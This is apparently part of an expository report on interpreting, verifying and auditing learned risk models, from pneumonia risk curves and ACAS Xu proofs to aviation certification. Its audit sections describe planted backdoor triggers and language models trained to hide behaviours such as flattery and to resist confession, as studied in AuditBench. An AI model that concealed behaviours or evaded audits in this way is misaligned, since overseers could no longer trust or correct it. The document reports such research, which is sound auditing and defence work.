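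Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained such a model on 9,847 pneumonia patients to predict which of them would die. It has 46 single inputs and ten pairs. On the age curve, patients under 50 score about −0.27, the score reaches zero at around 70, and it is about +0.35 at 86. For patients with a baseline of −2.2 (a 10% risk) and zero on every other term, the arithmetic is:

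- Age 40: −2.2 − 0.27 = −2.47, or 7.8%
- Age 86: −2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85, or 13.6%

No separate attribution method is needed, because the model computes its score by adding these numbers.

If the invented empty-road model were additive, with one term for the route and one for how clear the view is, the route term would span about 3.4 and the view term would be almost flat. Plots of the two terms would make the fault obvious. A good additive model of the junction would also need a pair term for route and view, since the two should interact.

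### The asthma curve

The pneumonia data come from a mid-1990s project that compared ways of deciding which patients to admit to hospital. One program, which learned simple rules, found that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS abstract for a talk by Caruana, reports that the doctors the team consulted thought the pattern was probably real. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide admissions would send home people who badly needed hospital care.

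The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, and the team assumed that they had learned the same thing. The team could easily have corrected them for asthma, for instance by retraining without that input, but it was more worried about similar faults that nobody had noticed, perhaps one affecting pregnant women. It therefore chose logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight that anyone can inspect and change.

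Two decades later, the additive model learned the same pattern, which is visible in its asthma curve. An engineer can delete the curve, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing any other term. The plots also revealed two suspicious patterns that the original project missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appear to lower the risk, possibly because those patients also receive earlier or more aggressive care.

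If nearly every asthma patient received intensive care, the data can't show the risk without it, so the new value on an edited curve has to come from medical judgement. The edit may also lower the model's accuracy on held-out records, because those records contain the same treatment effect. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unedited model as correct for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. Predicting who will die under the usual care is enough for an insurer, but a doctor has to decide what care to give.

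### What the curves leave out

The curves describe the model's behaviour exactly, but they don't explain why the data have that shape. Pneumonia risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and that the second may come from doctors treating patients over 85 differently, or from noise, but they can't tell which explanation is right. Adding or removing a correlated input and retraining the model would change some of the other curves.

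A curve can also cover a range with no data. The dataset has no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but the heart-rate curve spans that range and barely changes, which readers could mistake for a finding about normal heart rates. The entry is zero for 91% of patients, meaning that the rate was unmeasured or assumed to be normal. The researchers recommend showing the number of patients at each value beside the curve, which would expose such gaps.

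Large additive models are hard to read in full. Caruana and colleagues' model for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 4,456 terms, so they sorted the terms by their contribution to an individual patient's score. For one patient with an estimated risk of 93%, one of the largest contributions came from having been admitted 19 times in the past year. Sorting explains an individual score well, but a fault like the asthma curve could go unnoticed in a term that is rarely among a patient's largest contributions.

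### Proving a property of an aircraft network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of over two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, and together the networks use less than three megabytes.

The system has seven inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. Each network handles one combination of values for the last two and takes the other five as inputs. It scores five options (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

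Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still fail between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore built a solver that checks whole regions of inputs. One property they checked was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The engineer defines the region in numbers, and the solver searches it for an input that violates the property.

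An invented network with one input shows how this works. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, and its risk score is 0.2 + 0.5 × max(0, x − 0.5). To prove that the score never exceeds 0.5, the solver splits the problem into two cases:

- If x is at most 0.5, the unit is off and the score is 0.2.
- If x is above 0.5, the unit is on and the score is at most 0.45.

Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds for every x, including untested values. If the limit were 0.4, the solver would return a counterexample such as x = 1.

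The network is linear within each case, so standard methods can solve each one. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex starts from a provisional solution that may break the rules of some units, repairs those units one at a time, and splits into cases only when repeated repairs fail. It also calculates limits on each unit's value. After Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the units, these limits often determined which case applied to each remaining unit.

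| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With an intruder ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| With a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored option | Counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks |
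| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network tested |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in the one network tested |

The 35 failures resemble the invented empty-road case, except that the previous advice takes the place of the route. Katz and colleagues explain that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their last advice, even when the intruder is far away, and report this as acceptable behaviour. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a mismatch between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

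A proof covers only the stated region, which may be narrower than the plain-language version suggests. The first property covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with the two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, during which even a strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees. The proof therefore rules out an absurd answer but does not show whether the network gives good advice early enough.

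### Rules from on/off patterns

Solvers can check only properties that someone has specified. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) derived candidate properties from the network itself. They ran 384,221 inputs through one ACAS Xu network, recorded which units in each layer were on or off, and trained a decision tree to predict the advice from this pattern. Each path through the tree gives a candidate rule, such as "if these units are on and those are off, the advice is clear of conflict", which a solver can try to prove.

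One pattern in the fifth layer covered 109,417 of the inputs, and the team proved a narrower version of it within five minutes. They also proved 3,600 rules about regions of the original inputs and converted each region into plain ranges of distance, angle and speed. Under another rule, the advice is "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft when the intruder is directly behind, 48,608 feet away and on a particular heading. Experts on the system confirmed that this was correct and new to them. This kind of result is useful to an investigator because it proves that two sensor inputs do not affect the advice in a stated situation.

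Patterns can also speed up other proofs. For one property, the team proved separately that the input region leads to the pattern and that the pattern leads to the advice. Splitting the proof this way reduced the time from 31 minutes to seven. But the final pattern fixed the state of 48 of the layer's 50 units, so it helped the solver but did not give people a readable rule.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the method into a general tool. When the solver can't prove a rule, the tool narrows the region and tries again, if necessary until only one input is left. A proof for a single input always succeeds but is almost useless, so anyone who receives a "proved" rule should check how much it covers. The tool can also look for patterns that accompany mistakes. In a model that reads handwritten digits, one such rule was right 80% of the time on new images but caught only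 30% of the errors.

### Formal explanations

A formal explanation is a set of inputs S that, held at their actual values, guarantees the same decision however the other inputs vary within stated bounds:

if x′_i = x_i for every *i* in S, and |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every other *i*, then decision(x′) = decision(x)

The set of all inputs always qualifies as an explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it is small. The usual procedure frees one input at a time and uses a solver to check whether the decision can now change. If the solver proves that it can't, the input stays free. Otherwise the procedure resets the input to its actual value and adds it to the explanation.

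*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) illustrates this with a breast-cancer classifier that has nine inputs. The solver proved that inputs 1 to 5 and input 8 could vary without changing the prediction, found a counterexample for input 6, and ran out of time on inputs 7 and 9. The standard explanation is therefore inputs 6, 7 and 9, although 7 and 9 may not matter. De Palma and colleagues prefer to mark input 7 as unknown and let it vary. When they did, the solver found counterexamples for both 8 and 9. Input 8 had looked irrelevant only because input 7 was fixed, so the explanation depends on which other inputs may vary as well as on the model.

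*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) applies formal explanations to additive models in which a small network computes each curve. It distinguishes between an explanation from which no input can be dropped and the smallest possible explanation. In an invented example, the score is 1.0 above the decision threshold, and three inputs could lower it by at most 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. If the procedure frees the first input, it must then fix both of the others, because freeing either one as well could lower the score by 1.1. Fixing only the first input would have been enough, since the other two together can lower the score by at most 0.8.

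If the empty set suffices, no change to the inputs within the bounds can alter the decision. This is desirable when ε is small enough to allow only camera noise, but when ε is large enough to turn an empty road into a busy one, it means that the model does not use its input.

For the invented empty-road case, the investigator would fix the route at "left" and let every pixel take any value. The property to check should concern the score, for example that it stays between 0.75 and 0.85 for every possible image. Checking the decision would not help, because a sound estimator with a score of 0.44 also makes the car wait. A proof of the property would show more than any number of image swaps. A counterexample would be less informative, because it could be a pattern of coloured noise that no camera would record.

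### Present limits on network size

That proof is probably infeasible for a modern driving network. According to De Palma and colleagues, explanations with no unnecessary inputs are hard to compute beyond networks with tens of on/off units or models with few inputs. Their weaker version, which allows unknowns, works on networks with hundreds of thousands of units. For one digit classifier with about 230,000 units, the standard explanation covered so much of the image that it was useless. The pixels with counterexamples were more helpful because they showed a recognisable change from one digit to another.

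*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a way to save time by explaining a simplified network, built so that the guarantee also holds for the original, but it still calls scalability a major challenge. The models for in-car computers that Theodoridis and colleagues probed have up to four billion parameters, far more than the networks in the paper's experiments.

Verification solvers compete every year on standard problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and there were eleven in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes network verification as an open problem. The benchmarks now include image classifiers, but they still include the ACAS Xu networks, nine years after Reluplex.

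A solver can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Rounding makes some cases hard to judge, because many solvers use exact arithmetic while a computer running the network rounds every result. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on inputs and allow only a very small one on outputs, and a counterexample that relies on it cannot overturn another solver's proof. Katz and colleagues had also warned that, because of rounding, their solver's results were not strictly guaranteed.

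### Searching for the largest disagreement

Engineers often have an older model that they trust, such as a medical risk score in use for decades. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose searching for the input on which a new model f departs most from this reference f₀:

maximum deviation = max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

D measures the difference between the two outputs, and C, the certification set, contains every input the model might meet, however unlikely. In the invented empty-road case, the reference could be a sound estimator that gives 0.44 for a left turn with an empty view and 0.88 with something in view. The faulty model gives 0.80 for both, so the deviations are 0.36 and 0.08, and the search would return the empty road.

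The search is exact and fast for decision trees and for additive models without pair terms. In an additive model, a program can find the highest and lowest point of each curve separately and add them up, so the work grows in proportion to the number of inputs. For large collections of trees, the method gives upper and lower limits on the deviation. For neural networks, Wei and colleagues offer only a general search that runs the model on many inputs.

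A large deviation is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove a fault. In a model that predicts income, the search found a strange dip in the curve for capital losses between about $1,600 and $1,760. The dip was probably an artefact, because people who report such losses usually have high incomes. In a mortgage example, the trusted decision tree gave a low chance of approval to applicants whose debts were too high for their income, but the new additive model favoured them if they had requested preapproval. An expert might agree with the tree in that case. The tree also gave every applicant in another group the same probability, 0.652, while the new model gave lower probabilities to those with weaker finances, which looks like an improvement.

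Readable models can also explain a shield, which is separate software that blocks dangerous actions chosen by a learned controller. A shield's rules come from formal methods and can be as hard to read as a network. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) converts a shield into a hierarchy of decision trees. The top tree classifies a situation as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe, and smaller trees show which actions the shield allows there and why it blocks the others. These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield. They explain why the shield blocked an action but not why the controller chose it. Both the shield and the trees depend on an accurate model of the surroundings.

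### Whether to replace opaque models

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions rather than trying to explain opaque ones. As Wei and colleagues summarise her argument, an explanation produced after training never matches the model exactly, so an unusual case can look harmless in the explanation and still cause great harm. The autoencoders that reconstructed a robot policy's activations accurately, yet made the robot fail almost every attempt, illustrate this mismatch. An additive model avoids it because the curves that people inspect are the same ones the model uses to compute its estimate.

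One objection is that readable models are less accurate. Caruana and colleagues measured AUROC on both of their hospital tasks:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

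The additive models matched or beat the tree ensembles, so readability required almost no loss of performance on these tasks. The table includes no neural networks. On the same pneumonia data, the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the additive model with pairs. On another pneumonia dataset, they scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, but the study gives no result for an additive model. The inputs to all these models are measurements or findings that already have a meaning, such as temperature or a history of cancer.

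A camera pixel has no meaning on its own, so a risk curve for its brightness would be useless. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their rules may be hard to interpret for image networks. A readable driving model would need inputs such as "distance to the nearest vehicle" or "view blocked by a bus", which another network would have to compute from the images. That network could be as hard to interpret as any other. If it misclassified a hedge as a pedestrian, the risk score would be wrong even though the risk curves were easy to read.

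Splitting the system in this way would still help an investigator, much as SafeDQN's separate estimates of risk and utility do. The investigator could compare the named quantities with the recording to see whether the error arose in perception or in the risk calculation. But the risk model receives only the quantities someone has thought to name. The brake lights of the black SUV in Liu and colleagues' highway scene would raise the score only if "brake lights ahead" were one of them. Since the accuracy figures come from hospital records, they don't show how many such precursors a readable driving model would miss.

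## Testing whether an explanation can be trusted

Most camera-based estimators have no readable risk curves, so investigators explain them with heat maps, probes, patches or lists of training cases. Any of these methods can give a plausible but wrong explanation. For example, a heat map of an untrained network can look sensible. An expert who expects a model to use the road ahead will probably accept a map that highlights the road, even if the model uses something else. A better test than expert approval is whether the explanation predicts how the model will respond to an input that nobody has tried yet.

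### Turning an explanation into a prediction

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests an explanation by using it to predict how a model's answers will change when the input changes. In one case, a language model explaining a short program misstated the range of a function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 answers. One explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. If so, renaming them should remove the error. With the names "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. The program computes the same thing under either set of names, so little else could account for the difference.

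In the invented empty-road case, the explanation so far is that the route instruction sets the score and the camera barely matters. This fits all four runs in the two-by-two table, but every one of them used the same motion history, in which the car was slowing for the junction. A rival explanation is that the model gives a high score only when "left" and slowing occur together. The investigator writes down what each explanation predicts before running any new scenes:

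| New scene, all with the instruction "left" | Route alone | Route and slowing together | Sound estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another empty junction, car slowing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Junction with traffic, car slowing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Empty junction, car at a steady speed | 0.80 | Well below 0.80 | 0.44 |

The first two scenes can show that the model is not sound, but only the steady-speed scene can distinguish between the two explanations. The investigator should also decide in advance how close a score must be to count as a match, say within 0.05. Otherwise the investigator could easily accept a result of 0.65 as close enough.

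If the explanation is that the training data caused the failure, the investigator can also retrain the model on the same data from several random starting points. If all the copies fail to use the camera input, the data or the training procedure is probably the cause. If only the original fails to use it, the explanation may still be correct for the incident, but new data might not fix the problem. The investigator should compare risk scores, because copies that behave alike can have different internal features.

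### Shortcuts that the investigator does not know about

These steps test one explanation. To find out how often a method gives the right explanation, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so they plant the faults themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They gave the training images for one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

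They then checked whether the networks had learned the shortcut, since a network doesn't always learn a pattern in its training data. They added the mark to clean images and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with it. They classified a network as relying on the mark if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if they switched less than 10% of the time.

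The team compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the mark, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, but also 0.46 to 0.61 for normal networks given the same images. A heat map could therefore highlight the tag even when the model does not use it. All four methods did poorly at revealing the blurred background, even though the researchers knew where to look.

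An investigator who doesn't know about a shortcut may have only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods can't reliably detect the shortcut in that situation, but their results are less clear than that. On images without the tag, the maps of faulty and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, so the maps did differ. However, two normal networks might differ just as much, and someone with a single suspect model has no normal version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

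### Rediscovering planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier by altering a small share of its training images. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face. Others changed the texture of the whole picture, and four were ordinary objects. For instance, a fork in a photograph could make the network label the photograph "cicada".

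The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods the easy task of highlighting a trigger patch in an image that contained it. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector. The researchers then tested nine methods that generate pictures designed to provoke the wrong answer, so the user needs no image with the trigger. They showed the pictures to 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 for all nine combined. Each person tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

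No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for the texture triggers. People scored highest when shown the results of all nine methods together, but the difference was not statistically significant. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a new record on the same benchmark but still describes reliable diagnosis by people as a challenge.

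### Blind audits of risk models

In a blind audit, the auditor is not told which models are faulty. The closest such test for learned risk estimators is in Liu and Yang (2026), *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using records from a trial of 19,435 patients, and then made 24 flawed copies of the models. Some underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

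The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could submit invented patients and receive risk scores, but could not see each model's weights. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, missing only the smallest reversal. The three runs on each model always agreed, so they count as one case. With 24 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

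The auditor was better at finding the planted flaw than at leaving sound features alone. In 21 of 24 runs on clean models, it reported at least one problem. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check against the models, 60% failed. Most of the failures described real steps in risk that were smaller than the study's threshold, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The auditor listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, so its ranking was more useful than its full list.

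An explanation can correctly report that a model links a cue to danger even when the cue is not dangerous. The auditor also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two findings that together raise the risk. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships.

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, audit small networks of 433 to 4,801 parameters. The networks decided whether a radiotherapy request could go to automated planning or needed a physicist, and the correct decision followed four written rules. In some training sets, every request that broke a certain rule also broke another, so a network could ignore the first of the two and still score perfectly. Claude received the rules and the raw weights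 but could not run the networks or any code.

It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, including all 15 that ignored a rule or used a shifted threshold. It found only one of three hidden triggers, which affected requests with a tumour-region volume between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. When not pressed for an answer, it cleared only two of five healthy networks. Nusrat and Nusrat's ordinary tests against the written rules detected every flaw.

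Access to the weights seems to add little when the auditor can run enough experiments. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study by the researchers who ran the stroke audit, found that language models with a calculator audited simulated clinical networks equally well whether or not they had the weights. In the stroke audit, a purpose-written script also found all 24 flaws. The language model's instructions named the same three kinds of flaw that the script was written to find, so neither result shows how well an auditor finds a flaw that nobody anticipated.

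### What language-model audits add

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested less predictable faults. They trained 56 copies of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests, and not to admit it. The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

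With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied openings and let the model continue the text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough for human teams to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

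| Audit | Access | Planted faults found | Result on sound models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Yang | Risk scores only | 69 of 72 runs | At least one problem reported in 21 of 24 runs |
| Nusrat and Nusrat | Weights only | 16 of 18 networks | 2 of 5 networks cleared without prompting |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat alone | Conversation | 35.5% of runs | Not tested |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Conversation and generated prompts | 58.0% of runs | Not tested |

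These percentages are weak evidence of how often an auditor would find a shortcut in a driving model. A collision estimator returns a number, so an auditor can't question it in conversation, and the most successful tools have no obvious equivalent for it. The stroke audit is a better guide because it involved numerical risk scores, but those models had 25 named inputs that an auditor could change one at a time. With camera images, someone has to choose which objects to edit and then produce convincing edited images.

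### Faults that are too easy to find

A planted fault is a fair test only if it is about as hard to find as a real one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same habits into small language models in several ways. One habit was to mention submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that the different versions showed each habit about equally often, then tried to detect it from the models' activations.

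Detection depended heavily on the training method. Habits that the researchers had put into the original training data were often harder to find than habits added by a short round of training at the end. They were harder still to find in models trained to copy another model's outputs. Real shortcuts usually come from the original training data, so a detection rate measured on faults added afterwards may overstate how often real ones would be found. For the invented junction, engineers should alter the recorded left turns and retrain the whole model.

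Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested behaviours that nobody had planted. They asked a language model to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations had helped in earlier searches for planted behaviours, but none improved these predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's output included an explicit statement that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

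The researchers suggest that planted habits stand out because they bring up ideas that are absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural error, however, is often already in the input. If a tool detects "left turn" in the empty-road model, the investigator still has to show that the left turn raised the score, since it was certainly in the input. Steering and activation patching can test that link directly, but Karvonen and colleagues did not allow them, so their result is not evidence against those methods.

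### How much a warning is worth

Suppose engineers train 20 invented models that rely on a painted arrow and 20 that don't, and give all 40 to an investigator in random order. The investigator's method flags 16 of the faulty models and 5 of the sound ones. If 10% of the models in use have the fault, then among 1,000 models:

- 100 are faulty, and the method flags 80 of them
- 900 are sound, and the method flags 225 of them
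- 80 / (80 + 225) = 26% of the flagged models are faulty

A flag raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 26%, which justifies a closer look but not a recall. If a second method with the same rates also flags the model, and its errors are independent of the first method's, the chance rises to about 53%.

With only 20 models of each kind, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and the false-alarm rate from 11% to 47%. Depending on where the true rates fall within these ranges, between 12% and 48% of flagged models would be faulty. Testing additional sound models is often the best way to narrow this range, because most models in use are sound and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects many of them.

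### Disagreement and selective reporting

Two methods, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, may disagree because they measure different things. The investigator should work out what each result implies the model will output for a changed input, then run the model on that input.

A majority vote among attribution methods is unreliable because the methods can share a weakness. All four methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested gave some prominence to the hospital tag in networks that didn't use it, so their agreement would have been misleading. Agreement between a heat map and an image swap is stronger evidence because the two are less likely to fail for the same reason.

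Disagreement between methods also lets people choose the answer they prefer. Suppose an investigator tries five methods that have the same rates as in the invented test and make independent errors. The chance that at least one of them flags a sound model is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. For a faulty model, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A critic could therefore usually find a method that flags a sound model, and a manufacturer could usually find one that misses a fault. The same problem arises when someone tries many layers, baselines or scenes and publishes only the most striking result.

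The usual protection is to set the methods and criteria in advance and report every result. Liu and Yang set their judging rules before any audit and labelled the analyses they added later. They had expected at most 10% of the reported problems to fail their check, but 60% did, and they published that figure alongside their more favourable explanation of it. Before the first audit, they also found that error messages from the auditor's tool could expose the code that added the flaws, and they corrected this. Such a leak can inflate the detection rate because the audit is no longer blind.

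### Helping an operator and helping an investigator

An operator often has only seconds to decide whether to rely on one estimate, while an investigator has weeks to find out what is wrong with the model and can rerun it on thousands of inputs. An explanation that helps one may be useless to the other, so an experiment that tests explanations on people should give them the task the explanation is meant to support.

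Clinicians are operators when they use a model on individual cases. In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues found that image explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model. To benefit from such an image, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted region is irrelevant, conclude that the estimate is unreliable, and set it aside. A driver whose car brakes on an empty road has no time to do this. A plain warning that the camera's view is poor would probably help the driver more than a map of the pixels that influenced the risk estimate.

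Adebayo and colleagues gave 200 people a task closer to an investigator's. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. All the participants rated whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Uninformed: sound model | Uninformed: shortcut model | Warned: sound model | Warned: shortcut model |
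|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The heat maps and concept scores made uninformed participants slightly less willing to recommend the faulty model, but their rating of 3 was not a rejection. Participants rejected the model only when they had been warned and were shown the concept scores. Seeing influential training images lowered uninformed participants' ratings of the sound and faulty models equally, so it made them more cautious without helping them tell the two apart. Participants could not change an image and run the model again, the step that has settled most of the questions in the empty-road case.

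### When an inspection finds nothing

If 100 of 1,000 models rely on the arrow, the rates from the invented 40-model test imply that the method would leave 20 of those 100 and 675 of the other 900 unflagged. An unflagged model would therefore have a 20 / 695, or 2.9%, chance of relying on the arrow, down from 10% before the test. This is useful evidence about reliance on arrows, but not about other faults.

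Suppose the same method also flags 5 of 20 models that rely on image contrast. That equals its false-alarm rate, so the method can't detect this shortcut, and passing the test doesn't make a model any less likely to have it. Published tests have found similar failures. None of the methods Casper and colleagues tested helped people find the texture triggers, and the heat maps Adebayo and colleagues tested did not reliably reveal the blurred background. A clean result from any of these methods would be poor evidence that a chest X-ray model ignores the contrast or sharpness of a particular hospital's equipment.

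Whether an auditor finds a fault depends on its size as well as its kind. In the stroke audit, the reversal the auditor missed involved a risk factor with a log-odds effect of 0.29, while the other reversed factors had effects of 0.44 to 1.75. The two missed triggers in the radiotherapy networks suggest that rare faults are even harder to find. Even a method that finds all 20 planted faults could have a true detection rate of only about 86%.

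An investigator who finds no shortcuts should therefore report which shortcuts the method can detect and how reliably, because "no shortcuts found" alone suggests that the method would have caught any of them. For the invented model, the investigator could defensibly report that the method found no reliance on painted arrows, and that in a blind test it detected 16 of 20 arrow shortcuts of a stated strength and wrongly flagged 5 of 20 sound models.

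## Using inspection results in certification

If an investigator reports that a method found no reliance on painted arrows, a certifier still has to decide what that adds to the case for approval. In certification, an independent body checks a product against a law or standard. The laws and standards that apply to learned risk estimators, several of them still drafts, mostly require evidence about behaviour, training data and operating limits. Some mention explanation methods, but none appears to require a manufacturer to examine a network's activations.

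### Aviation

Aircraft manufacturers want learned models for jobs such as perception in poor visibility, which *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes as hard to solve with conventional engineering. Conventional aircraft software is approved through traceability, in which engineers link every requirement to the code that implements it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that this fails for neural networks because no requirements document specifies the weights. The paper also says that networks break the assumption that the same input always gives the same output, which is misleading because a network with fixed weights normally does repeat its outputs. Certification is difficult because nobody can identify which weights implement a given requirement.

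The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed the problem in a concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024. The paper isn't binding, but applicants can use it until formal rules exist. It centres on learning assurance, a development process with checks on the data, the training and the finished model. EASA considers explanation impractical without that groundwork, and concedes that the groundwork may still leave the inside of a complex network too opaque. The paper treats three groups separately:

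- **Users**, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, need explanations while they work. EASA proposes to judge these by whether they are understandable, relevant, timely, valid and pitched at the right level of detail.
- **Developers and certifiers** need explanations that strengthen the link between inputs and outputs and help to detect remaining bias and unintended behaviour.
- **Safety investigators** need recordings from which they can reconstruct what the system received and did.

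The applicant chooses and documents the explanation methods. For image networks, EASA suggests saliency maps, pictures of activations and images that strongly activate a unit, but only as examples, so an applicant could meet the objective without examining any activations. The objective doesn't require testing the chosen method on models with known faults, so a saliency map that barely depends on the trained weights might be accepted.

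EASA is developing formal rules for trustworthy AI. According to a conference paper by EASA (2026), the agency published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says a second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation rules. The current proposal would bar models from learning while in operation, require organisations to keep traceable records for investigations, and initially limit how critical a learned system's function may be. EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no human present.

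The industry's own standard is late. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on the document, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. In June 2026, however, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives a new target of December 2026. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued initial guidance, but *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

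### Road vehicles, medical devices and the AI Act

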